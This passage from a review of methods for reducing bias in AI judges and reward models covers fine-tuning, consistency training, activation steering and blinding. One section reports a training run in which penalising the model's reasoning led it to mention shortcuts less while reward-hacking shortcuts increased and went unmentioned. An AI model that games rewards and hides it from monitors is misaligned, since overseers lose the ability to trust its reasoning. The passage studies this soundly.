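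Reward models write no reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues trained them on the scores they gave to a right answer, an ordinary wrong answer and one or more wrong answers with a cue. The loss was

loss = −log( e^(s(right)/τ) / sum of e^(s/τ) over all the answers )

where s is an answer's score and τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in score count. Suppose a reward model gives the right answer 2, the ordinary wrong answer 1 and the wrong answer with a cue 2.5. The loss is 1.35. If the score of the answer with the cue drops to 1, the loss falls to 0.24.

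The table compares this training with ordinary training on the same kind of data without the added cues. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Right without the cue | Right with the cue | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | With biased examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
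| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | With biased examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | With biased examples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Training on biased examples cut the rate by about half for written verdicts and by nearly two thirds or more for scores. The examples mattered more than the new loss. When Zhou and colleagues added them to the Qwen reward model's ordinary training and kept the old loss, the model's rate fell from 33.3% to 14.4%.

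The judges lost a modest amount of accuracy. Without a cue, they were right 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points less often than after ordinary training. Agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points, while results on three other tests changed by less than 3 points in either direction. Adding more biased examples did not help. With one biased pair for every four ordinary pairs, the judge that wrote its verdicts had a rate of 10.8%. With equal numbers of each, the rate was 11.9%, and agreement on one general test dropped from 60.7% to 53.2%.

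These rates are averages over all the biases. Zhou and colleagues report a separate rate for each bias only for the eighteen existing judges, so it is unclear which biases the training reduced most, or whether it made any worse.

### From favouring a cue to distrusting it

After training on biased examples, all three judges were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate with the cue than without it. A judge that ignored the cue should be about equally accurate either way. All eighteen existing judges lost accuracy when the cue was present, so rewriting had not simply made the pairs easier. The trained judges may have overcorrected by learning to treat the cue as a sign of a wrong answer.

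The bias sensitivity rate can't detect this, because in most of the tests the cue favours the worse answer. The loss for reward models even encourages distrust of the cue. In the example above, the two wrong answers ended with equal scores of 1, as they should if they are equally bad. But lowering the score of the answer with the cue to 0 would reduce the loss from 0.24 to 0.14.

Gender and race are an exception, because the training examples emphasised these cues in wrong answers, whereas the benchmark puts them in right ones. If fine-tuning taught a judge to distrust "I am a woman", the judge would do worse on those two tests and would have a new social bias. The average could hide this, because gender and race make up only 14% of the pairs for written verdicts and 21% for scores.

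A more favourable possibility is that the judges became better at finding mistakes in answers that a language model had written or rewritten, which would also raise accuracy on the altered pairs. Putting the same cues in correct answers would distinguish the two explanations, because only a judge that distrusted the cues would lose accuracy.

### Rewarding equal verdicts

A developer can instead train the judge to give the same verdict to both versions of a counterfactual pair. For a judge that scores answers, a simple loss is

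loss = (s(x) − y)² + λ (s(x) − s(T(x)))²

where s(x) and s(T(x)) are again the scores without and with the cue, and y is the correct score. The first term rewards accuracy and the second, the consistency term, rewards equal treatment. The number λ sets how much consistency counts.

Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and the judge gives it a 6 but gives a padded version an 8. With λ = 1, the loss is 0 + 4 = 4. If the judge gives both versions a 7, the loss falls to 1, and if it gives both a 6, the loss is zero. The consistency term penalizes a gap equally whichever version scores higher, so unlike the loss in the previous example, it does not reward a judge for scoring the padded version too low.

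The consistency term has its own weaknesses. Without the first term, a judge could reach a loss of zero by giving every answer a 5. The method also assumes that the cue doesn't affect quality, so a developer who pairs short answers with longer and more complete ones would train the judge to undervalue completeness. Nor does it correct bias based on anything the two versions share. A judge that learns to treat two names equally on the same résumé could still favour graduates of a particular college.

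Bias-augmented consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when a biasing cue is present as it gave without the cue, so it does not need a correct score. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained a model on one cue, a suggested answer in the question. This reduced biased reasoning on that cue and, to a lesser extent, on cues not used in training. But if the model's answer without the cue is wrong, the training teaches it to repeat the mistake.

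Consistency training can also make a model's internal activations more alike with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares this method with training on outputs, testing both on flattery of users and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, while training on activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. The authors had expected training on activations to work better.

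Tests of these methods can have the same weakness as JudgeBiasBench. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with and without the user's stated opinion, which always favours a wrong answer. A model that automatically rejected the user's opinion would therefore do as well as one that ignored it. The test would be more informative if the user were sometimes right.

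Ignoring every cue would also be a mistake, because some features that mislead a judge in one case are useful in another. A genuine citation, for example, is a reason to trust a claim. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a model with this problem, which follows cues less but does not learn which ones deserve weight.

### Rewarding the wording of the reasons

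Developers can also train a judge on the reasons it writes, for example by penalising any reason that mentions a candidate's race. The judge could avoid the penalty by no longer letting race affect its verdicts, but it could also just stop mentioning race. The second change is probably easier to learn, since only the wording has to change. In the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, such a penalty would never have applied, because the models' reasoning never mentioned race even when race affected their decisions.

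*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly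 quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in open discussion. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which can also become more common as a model learns what earns a reward.

The run did not concern bias in a judge, so its figures are no basis for predicting how a judge would behave. But penalizing a judge for biased-sounding reasons would create the same incentive. It could also make the bias harder to find, because the reasons would show fewer signs of it.

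Rewarding good reasons is less risky but may achieve little by itself. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning about biased examples, its bias sensitivity rate fell only from 26.9% to 26.4%. Rewarding right verdicts alone lowered the rate to 12.7%, and combining the two lowered it to 10.8%. The imitation stage was short, so a longer one might have had more effect.

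### Prejudice against a dialect

An earlier study found a similar gap between what models wrote about a group and how they treated its members. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 texts in African American English and in Standardised American English. The prompts did not state the writer's race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and sentence them to death.

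When the prompts asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved those answers without reducing the prejudice against the dialect. Raters can easily spot an insulting description of a racial group, but they are less likely to notice that a model recommends a worse job to someone who writes "he be working", because they would have to compare two outputs to see it.

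These models are now several years old, and later evidence is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found biases against African American language in reward models. In the JudgeBiasBench tests, the seven existing reward models changed 18% to 55% of their right verdicts to wrong ones when a statement of racial identity was put before the better answer. But the other answer had no such statement, so the models may have penalised an irrelevant remark rather than the identity. Most of the newer models in the hiring audits either treated Black and White names alike or favoured Black ones. A judge could favour a name that signals a group and still penalise the way some members of that group write, so a test with names can't replace a test with dialects.

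### Biases outside the training data

Developers can train only on biases that they know about. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate detector to look for four biases: length, order, majority opinion and positive tone. The detector reads a judge's verdict and, if it finds bias, writes an analysis. The judge then reconsiders. This doesn't change the judge's weights, so it also works with commercial models. The detector, which comes in four sizes, improved accuracy and consistency across eight judges.

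*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests RBD-8B, the version with eight billion parameters, on newer judges and on three biases absent from its training data. The table shows the percentage-point change from the standard prompt, measured in consistency for order bias and in accuracy for the other biases.

| Cue | In the detector's training data | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
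| Length | Yes | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Majority opinion | Yes | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Positive tone | Yes | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Order | Yes | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Fabricated citations | No | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Confident phrasing | No | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | No | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

On the three new biases, the detector lowered accuracy in five of nine cases. The losses were small, between 5 and 13 of the 500 items in each test. The detector helped all three judges with fabricated citations, so some of what it had learned transferred.

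The detector did worst on order bias, which was in its training data, so unfamiliar biases can't be the whole explanation. It may have learned from mistakes by older judges that current ones no longer make in the same way. Yin and colleagues, who ran the test, expect a detector trained on the new biases to do better on them. But a developer would still have to discover each bias first, including unexpected ones such as the preference for a formal tone that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions.

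### Signs that training reached the cause

A change near the model's output can lower its bias score while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) found a way to check for this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to predict people's occupations from their biographies, with a final layer that turned the model's internal activations into a prediction. They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model identified that occupation for women than for men.

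With ordinary training, the correlation was 0.76. When Orgad and colleagues removed examples until each occupation had as many women as men, it fell to 0.32. When they then froze the rest of the model and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of a model never trained on balanced data. In another experiment, they trained only the final layer on balanced data and left the language model underneath unchanged, and the correlation was 0.15.

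Other training reduced bias in more than the final layer. Orgad and colleagues trained a model to work out whom a pronoun referred to, adding copies of the examples with male words changed to female ones. The gap between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that contradicted it fell from 6.6 points to 2.3. After they retrained the final layer on the original data, the gap was 3.7, compared with 6.1 for the model trained without the added examples. More bias returned when a small classifier could still easily predict gender from the activations. This makes the classifier's accuracy a useful warning sign, although a judge can represent someone's gender without it affecting the verdict.

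Later training can also bring a bias back. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, applied three debiasing methods to seven language models and found that the models relearned social biases when fine-tuned for specific tasks. A developer who removes a bias from a general model and then trains that model as a judge should measure the bias after the last stage of training.

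Reward models have a final layer much like the one in these experiments, so developers could run the same check on them. For a judge that writes its verdicts, a rough equivalent is to train it briefly on ordinary judging data. If its bias quickly returns to the old level, while the bias of a judge that never had the remedy stays about the same, the remedy probably only hid the bias.

Training against fabricated citations fixes the cause of a judge's bias if it teaches the judge to check claims whether or not they come with a source. Such a judge should be as accurate when the right answer has a fabricated citation as when the wrong one does. If it had only learned to distrust the citations in its training data, it would probably be less accurate when the right answer has the fabricated citation. A judge that checks claims should also handle kinds of false authority that were not in its training,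 such as an invented court ruling or a false claim to be a doctor, and remain accurate after further training on ordinary examples.

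## Editing the judge's internal activations

Activation steering changes the numbers that the judge computes while it reads, before they affect the verdict, without changing the prompt or the judge's weights. The edit therefore doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction, and a developer can switch it off at any time. But the developer has to find the bias among thousands of numbers and change it without affecting the rest of the judgement.

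### How the edits work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The list marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, much as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction in this space specifies how much each number changes relative to the others, just as "north-east" on the map means moving equally far north and east.

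Many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions. To find the direction for a cue, a researcher runs the model on inputs with the cue and inputs without it, then subtracts the averages:

difference = average activation with the cue − average activation without it

Features unrelated to the cue mostly cancel out in the averages. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction v of length 1. The position of an activation h along v is its projection, h · v, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results.

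Researchers commonly use three edits, where h′ is the activation after the edit:

- **Adding or subtracting the direction:** h′ = h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts.
- **Projecting the direction out:** h′ = h − (h · v)v. This moves the activation's position along v to zero.
- **Affine editing:** h′ = h − (h · v − b)v. This moves the position to b, the midpoint between the average positions of two groups.

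As a simplified example, suppose a model has only two numbers in each activation. The activations average (10, 10) for résumés from group A and (4, 2) for résumés from group B. The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so v is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the group averages are 14 and 4, and their midpoint is 9. The table shows how each edit changes the activations for two résumés that are identical except for the name.

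| Edit | Group A résumé | Group B résumé | Positions along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (11, 8) | (5, 0) | 13 and 3 |
| Subtract 5v | (8, 4) | (2, −4) | 8 and −2 |
| Project out | (3.2, −2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 and 0 |
| Affine edit | (8.6, 4.8) | (8.6, 4.8) | 9 and 9 |

Subtracting the same amount from both résumés leaves them as far apart as before, so subtraction helps only if the developer applies it just to the inputs that have the cue. Projecting out and affine editing both move the two résumés to the same position. Projecting out moves them to zero, which is outside the range between the two group averages, so later layers may receive values they rarely receive otherwise. Affine editing keeps the position within that range.

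In real models, a cue usually changes the activations in several directions at once, so editing along one direction removes only part of that change.

### Adding and subtracting a bias

A direction could track a cue without affecting the verdict. To test this, Xu and colleagues edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it scored answers from 1 to 10. They estimated a direction for each bias from answers whose scores dropped by at least 2 points when they added the cue. They then added that direction to the model's activations for clean answers at a single layer.

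They chose the edit strength that moved scores the most, provided that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores and the edit disturbed the ranking of the answers no more than a real cue in the text did. The table shows how far the scores moved, measured as the smallest average change, in points, that would turn the original distribution of scores into the new one.

| Cue | Real cue in the text | The cue's own direction | Another bias's direction | Random direction |
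|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and a note saying that claims lack sources | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Note that most reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Note linking the author to a disliked group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Note that no human has reviewed the answer | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The bias directions moved scores about 6 to 11 times as far as random directions of the same length, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. Directions for other biases had a little less than half the effect of the direction for the bias being tested, but far more than random directions. The biases therefore seem to partly overlap inside the model and partly be distinct.

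The edits moved scores about twice as far as the real cues did. This shows that the direction can lower a score, but not how much of the ordinary bias depends on it. Xu and colleagues similarly claim only that editing the direction is enough to change biased scores, and that the judge may also produce such scores in other ways. They present the edit as a test for causes, not as a proposed remedy.

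The results for subtraction are more relevant to a remedy. When Xu and colleagues subtracted the direction from the judge's activations for answers whose scores a cue had lowered, the edit closed 62% of the gap to the original score distribution for missing sources, 61% for bad reviews and 52% for unreviewed answers. On answers not used to estimate the direction, it closed 54%, 51% and 45%. The edit therefore undid about half of the bias, less than the paper's description of restored fair scores suggests.

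For comparison, having a language model rewrite the answer to neutralise the cue closed only 9% to 15% of the gap. Deleting the inserted text would have restored the original input. Xu and colleagues left out that comparison because users wouldn't normally know which words someone had added.

One reason for the incomplete correction may be that the bias has more than one dimension. For the five biases Xu and colleagues analysed this way, the main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in how the cue changed activations, while the top five directions together accounted for 83% to 89%. Editing more directions might remove more of the bias, but it could also remove more of the information the judge needs.

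Editing the activations more strongly along one direction can also change which answers rank above others. When Xu and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.85 between the edited and original rankings, subtraction closed only 38% to 45% of the gap.

The bigger obstacle is knowing when to subtract the direction. Xu and colleagues applied the edit only to answers they already knew had lost at least 2 points. An ordinary user has no copy without the cue to compare against, so they can't tell which answers lost points. Subtracting the direction for every answer would probably also raise the scores of answers that never had the cue, as in the example with two résumés.

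A developer might solve this by reading the activations first and steering only when they indicate a problem. Xu and colleagues used positions along the bias directions to predict whether a cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks absent from training, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82. Given one harmed answer and one fairly scored answer, it would therefore identify the harmed one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the text, had an AUC of 0.62. Xu and colleagues did not test using the predictor to decide when to steer.

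### The affine edit in hiring

The affine edit doesn't require the developer to know which résumés will suffer, because it moves every résumé to the same point. Karvonen and Marks used it on the four open models in their hiring audit, where fairness instructions had left racial gaps of up to 12 percentage points. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on short descriptions of people from the dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. Average the activations at each layer for White and Black people, and separately for men and women.
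2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, then scale the whole list to a length of 1.
3. Find the average position of each group along this direction, and calculate the midpoint.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every token's activation to the midpoint for race and to the midpoint for gender, at every layer.

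The division in step 2 is a simple form of whitening. It prevents a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction. Karvonen and Marks found that it helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' general abilities.

With the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The prompts still contained the fairness instructions, so these results reflect both remedies together. But the same instructions had failed without the edit, so the edit probably caused the improvement.

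The result is more convincing because the directions came from short, synthetic descriptions, while the test used real résumés and details about real companies. Karvonen and Marks contrast this with earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased information about race from two smaller models. Their method reduced bias by about half but generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

The edit had some drawbacks. The table shows its effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of candidates the model accepted in the realistic hiring task.

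| Model | MMLU score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge was negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. Projecting the directions out completely did much more harm to the Gemma-3 models, which stopped giving valid answers. Such damage can occur when an edit moves activations outside their normal range, and the Gemma-3 models have unusually large activations.

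Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to reduced bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the edit closed a racial gap by raising the less favoured group to the other's level, the overall rate would rise by half the gap. No average gap in the study exceeded 12 points, so this would add at most 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add at most another 6, for a total of 12. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

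An employer with a fixed number of interviews to offer would have to adjust the cutoff after the edit and measure the gap again, because the acceptance rate affects the size of the gap. The audit also had no correct answers to compare decisions against, so it couldn't show whether the edited models chose better candidates. A knowledge test such as MMLU doesn't measure this either.

### When a preference is sometimes deserved

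A name should never affect a hiring decision, so the developer can safely remove its whole effect. Self-preference is harder to correct because the judge's own answer is sometimes better. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only the undeserved part of this preference.

Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on which summary was better. When Llama chose its own summary, the researchers called the self-preference legitimate if the majority also chose it and illegitimate if the majority chose the other. They also tracked cases of agreement, where both Llama and the majority preferred GPT-3.5's summary. They ran each comparison in both orders and discarded those where the order changed the verdict.

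The researchers made some steering vectors by subtracting the average activation for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones, and others by repeatedly adjusting a vector until the desired verdict became more likely. They made each kind both with and without telling the judge which summary was its own.

They compared these vectors with two simpler remedies. In the first, they added a reminder to the prompt that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, but told the judge to choose its own summary if that was objectively better. In the second, they used preference tuning, a form of fine-tuning, to train the judge to choose the majority's favourite. The table gives the reported percentages of verdicts that changed.

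| Remedy | Illegitimate self-preference | Legitimate self-preference | Agreement on the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| Preference tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Adjusted vector, authorship shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| Adjusted vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |

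The row for the reminder makes little sense as labelled, because it would mean that the reminder changed none of the undeserved choices but all of the deserved ones, the opposite of its intended effect. More likely, 100 and 88 are the percentages of correct verdicts that stayed the same, which is how Barzdukas and colleagues define stability elsewhere in the paper. In that case, the reminder changed almost nothing. They don't explain the discrepancy.

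The row for the adjusted vector with authorship shown may have the same problem. If 78 is the percentage of verdicts kept, the vector changed 22% of legitimate choices and 23% of illegitimate ones, which is what a weak push away from the judge's own summaries would do. The figures for preference tuning, however, must be percentages of verdicts changed. Otherwise, training the judge to agree with the majority would have overturned about nine in ten of the verdicts on which the judge and the majority already agreed.

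Three vectors corrected 97% of illegitimate self-preference, but the two averaged vectors also overturned 93% and 87% of legitimate self-preference. The adjusted vector overturned 47%, or 53% if the reported figure is the share of verdicts kept. On either reading, the vectors made the judge less likely to choose its own summaries but did little to help it recognise which of them deserved to win.

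A judge that always chose the summary by GPT-3.5 would correct every case of illegitimate self-preference, overturn every legitimate one and leave every agreement unchanged. The averaged vectors came fairly close to this pattern and may have made the judge less accurate overall. In a test with 100 cases of each kind, the averaged vector with authorship shown would correct 97 wrong verdicts and spoil 113 correct ones. The best adjusted vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. Preference tuning would correct 49 and spoil 19, a net gain of 30.

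The labels for illegitimate self-preference, which matter most, are also doubtful. People who checked the votes for Barzdukas and colleagues agreed with the majority in 84.7% of the cases labelled legitimate but only 43.8% of those labelled illegitimate. Since there were only two summaries to choose from, people preferred Llama's own summary in most of the cases labelled illegitimate. Many of the "corrections" may therefore have replaced a reasonable verdict.

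Later work also suggests that researchers had overestimated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of similar ability to estimate how much apparent self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty about which answer is better. This control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76% on a set of mathematics problems, but on MMLU it remained statistically significant in seven of the eleven models tested. Self-preference is therefore real in some settings, but a judge may also wrongly choose its own answer just because the question is hard.

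*Breaking the Mirror* tested one small judge on one dataset of news articles, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't describe a separate set of examples for the final test. The prompt that revealed authorship also told the judge to consider its own writing preferences, which could have encouraged the bias. The 97% figure is good evidence that steering can reverse a judge's choices, but not that it makes them fairer.

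### Removing an attribute and stopping its use

A judge can represent an attribute without using it. In the example with two numbers, the résumés had activations of (11, 8) and (5, 0), so the activations distinguish the groups. If the judge's score is the sum of the two numbers, the résumés get 19 and 5. But if the score is four times the first number minus three times the second, both get 20, so the group doesn't affect the score even though the activations still differ.

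Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the use of race and gender in decisions without trying to erase every trace of them. This is usually the right aim, because a judge may need the information for other purposes. A judge that couldn't distinguish men from women might miss an error in a summary that called a female minister "he".

Erasing an attribute is also harder than it seems. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg studied word embeddings from which other researchers had tried to remove gender bias, partly by projecting out a direction between male and female words. Standard tests showed much less bias afterward, but words with similar stereotypes still lay close together, and a classifier could recover their former gender associations. For example, "nurse" might be no closer to "she" than to "he" but still be close to "receptionist".

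Researchers later developed more thorough methods. Karvonen and Marks describe one called LEACE, which makes the average activations of two groups identical, so that a linear classifier, which separates groups with a weighted sum and a cutoff, can't tell them apart. Their own edit doesn't guarantee this, because they rescale the direction in step 2. The averages can still differ slightly, so even a linear classifier might detect some information about race.

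Two groups' activations can have the same average after an edit and still be distinguishable. Suppose that, along some direction, the edited activations are −2 or 2 for one group and −1 or 1 for the other. Both groups average zero and no single cutoff separates them, but the distance from zero always identifies the group. A language model's later layers can compute rules like this, so an attribute that seems to be gone at one layer may reappear at the next. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

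Traces of an attribute are a warning sign, but only a counterfactual pair can show whether they affect the verdict.

### Side effects

A lower bias score after steering can have an unwelcome explanation. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied this with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions don't give enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown". For these, the bias score is

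score = share of questions answered with a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model names a person in 90% of cases and follows the stereotype in 70% of those, its score is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If steering makes it name a person in only 45% of cases, the score falls to 0.18, even if the model still follows the stereotype in 70% of those.

Steering had a similar effect on several models. In one test across six categories, it wrongly changed the answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 questions with a known answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions in all eleven categories. On questions with a known answer, where the score doesn't depend on how often the model answers, the score moved closer to zero in only four categories. On Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, steering mostly changed the preference and hardly affected how often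 the model answered.

The edits to Qwen2.5-7B were extreme, which may have made the side effects worse. Li and colleagues used a version of projection with a strength of 8, although a strength of 1 would have removed the direction exactly. A strength of 8 reverses the activation's component along the direction and makes it seven times as large.

They also found that a one-line prompt reduced stereotyped preferences about age more than any steering method in the same comparison, so steering is not always stronger than an instruction. Their original steering direction worked less well than one designed to change the model's preference without changing how often it answered. For a judge that can declare a tie, the equivalent check would be to count ties before and after the edit.

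Other side effects may have no obvious connection to the bias. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three open models toward behaviours such as thoroughness and initiative, and measured 67 behaviours each time. Steering toward one behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Much of the variation reflected whether the model explained more or became terser.

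Choosing a direction unlike the directions for other important behaviours may not avoid these side effects, because similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in them. The effect of one behaviour on another could also change when the two were swapped. Steering one model to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict this difference, because it gives the same result whichever direction comes first.

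Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from the model's unsteered activations. It was correct in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged when predicting whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The forecast could help a developer decide what to test, but it is too unreliable to replace the tests.

Newer methods are designed to limit the damage. COAST, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), looks for the least disruptive edit that moves the activation a required amount toward the chosen direction. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) recommends trying a range of steering strengths and measuring both bias and accuracy at each one. For a judge, the accuracy test should use judging tasks with known answers, including some where the answer favoured by the bias should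 win.

### Who can use these edits

These edits require access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models usually don't have. Karvonen and Marks could test the affine edit only on their four open models, although the commercial models in their audit also showed gaps. The companies that run commercial models could apply the edits themselves or offer them as a setting.

Even with access, a developer can't simply copy a direction from one model to another. Xu and colleagues compared the directions for three biases in Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges, after aligning the models' activations as well as they could. The similarity was 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A direction from another model might therefore remove some of the bias, but probably less than one estimated from the judge itself.

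## Hiding the cue, swapping the order and using panels

Users who can't fine-tune a judge or edit its activations can still change how they use it. They can hide the cue from the judge, or they can try to cancel the bias by asking twice, correcting the results or pooling several judges' verdicts. These methods don't depend on the judge following an instruction to be fair, but each suits only certain biases.

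### Removing names, labels and formatting

If a program deletes the names from two otherwise identical résumés, the judge receives the same text twice, so its expected score is the same for both, however biased it is. Blinding therefore works even if nobody knows the size or direction of the bias. It also works better than telling the judge to disregard race and gender. In Christian and Mazor's tests, that instruction moved the judge's answers further from the ones it gave when blinded.

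Authorship labels are just as easy to delete. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes judges scoring identical material under different labels. In one comparison, the judge's own material averaged 5.16 when labeled "self" and 4.60 when labeled "other". Another model's material averaged 5.09 and 4.52. The label moved the score by almost 0.6 points, while the true author made a difference of less than 0.1. Deleting the label would remove the larger effect.

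A program can also strip headings, bold type and bullet points from both answers, as Soumik recommends. This is riskier because layout sometimes helps the reader. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version of every mathematics answer but had no net preference in creative writing. This may be because lists and equations are more useful in technical answers. Users who care about layout could have a judge score the plain text first, then assess the layout separately.

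### What blinding leaves behind

Removing a name from a résumé doesn't remove other clues to the applicant's group, such as the college affiliations in Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested other clues in résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. Some versions listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with a particular ethnicity and gender.

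Models could identify ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.92 and gender with scores of at least 0.91, where 1 means every classification is right. When each version of a résumé competed with a copy that had no details suggesting ethnicity or gender, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés with details associated with Chinese or White candidates generally did best.

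Some of these details could be relevant to a job. A robotics club, for example, may suggest technical interest. But when the versions differed only in the stated language, which no job required, the one associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models tested.

Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone with an F1 of about 0.97. Deleting the languages too may not be enough to hide it. The researchers removed the other details first and the languages last, so they didn't test a résumé that omitted languages but still mentioned volunteering at a mosque. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines this question with 620 résumés, because recruiters can easily delete a languages field but not every hint in the prose. Each deletion also removes information about the candidate, so eventually the judge has too little left to assess.

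### Recognising an unlabelled answer

A judge may recognise its own writing without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models compare pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions about long passages. When a judge's own answer was wrong, choosing that answer had a correlation of 0.63 with recognising it as its own.

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and less likely to wrongly choose it. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the edits probably did more than make the answers worse.

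Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. Blinding can't remove this preference, because a judge has to use its beliefs to decide which answer is right.

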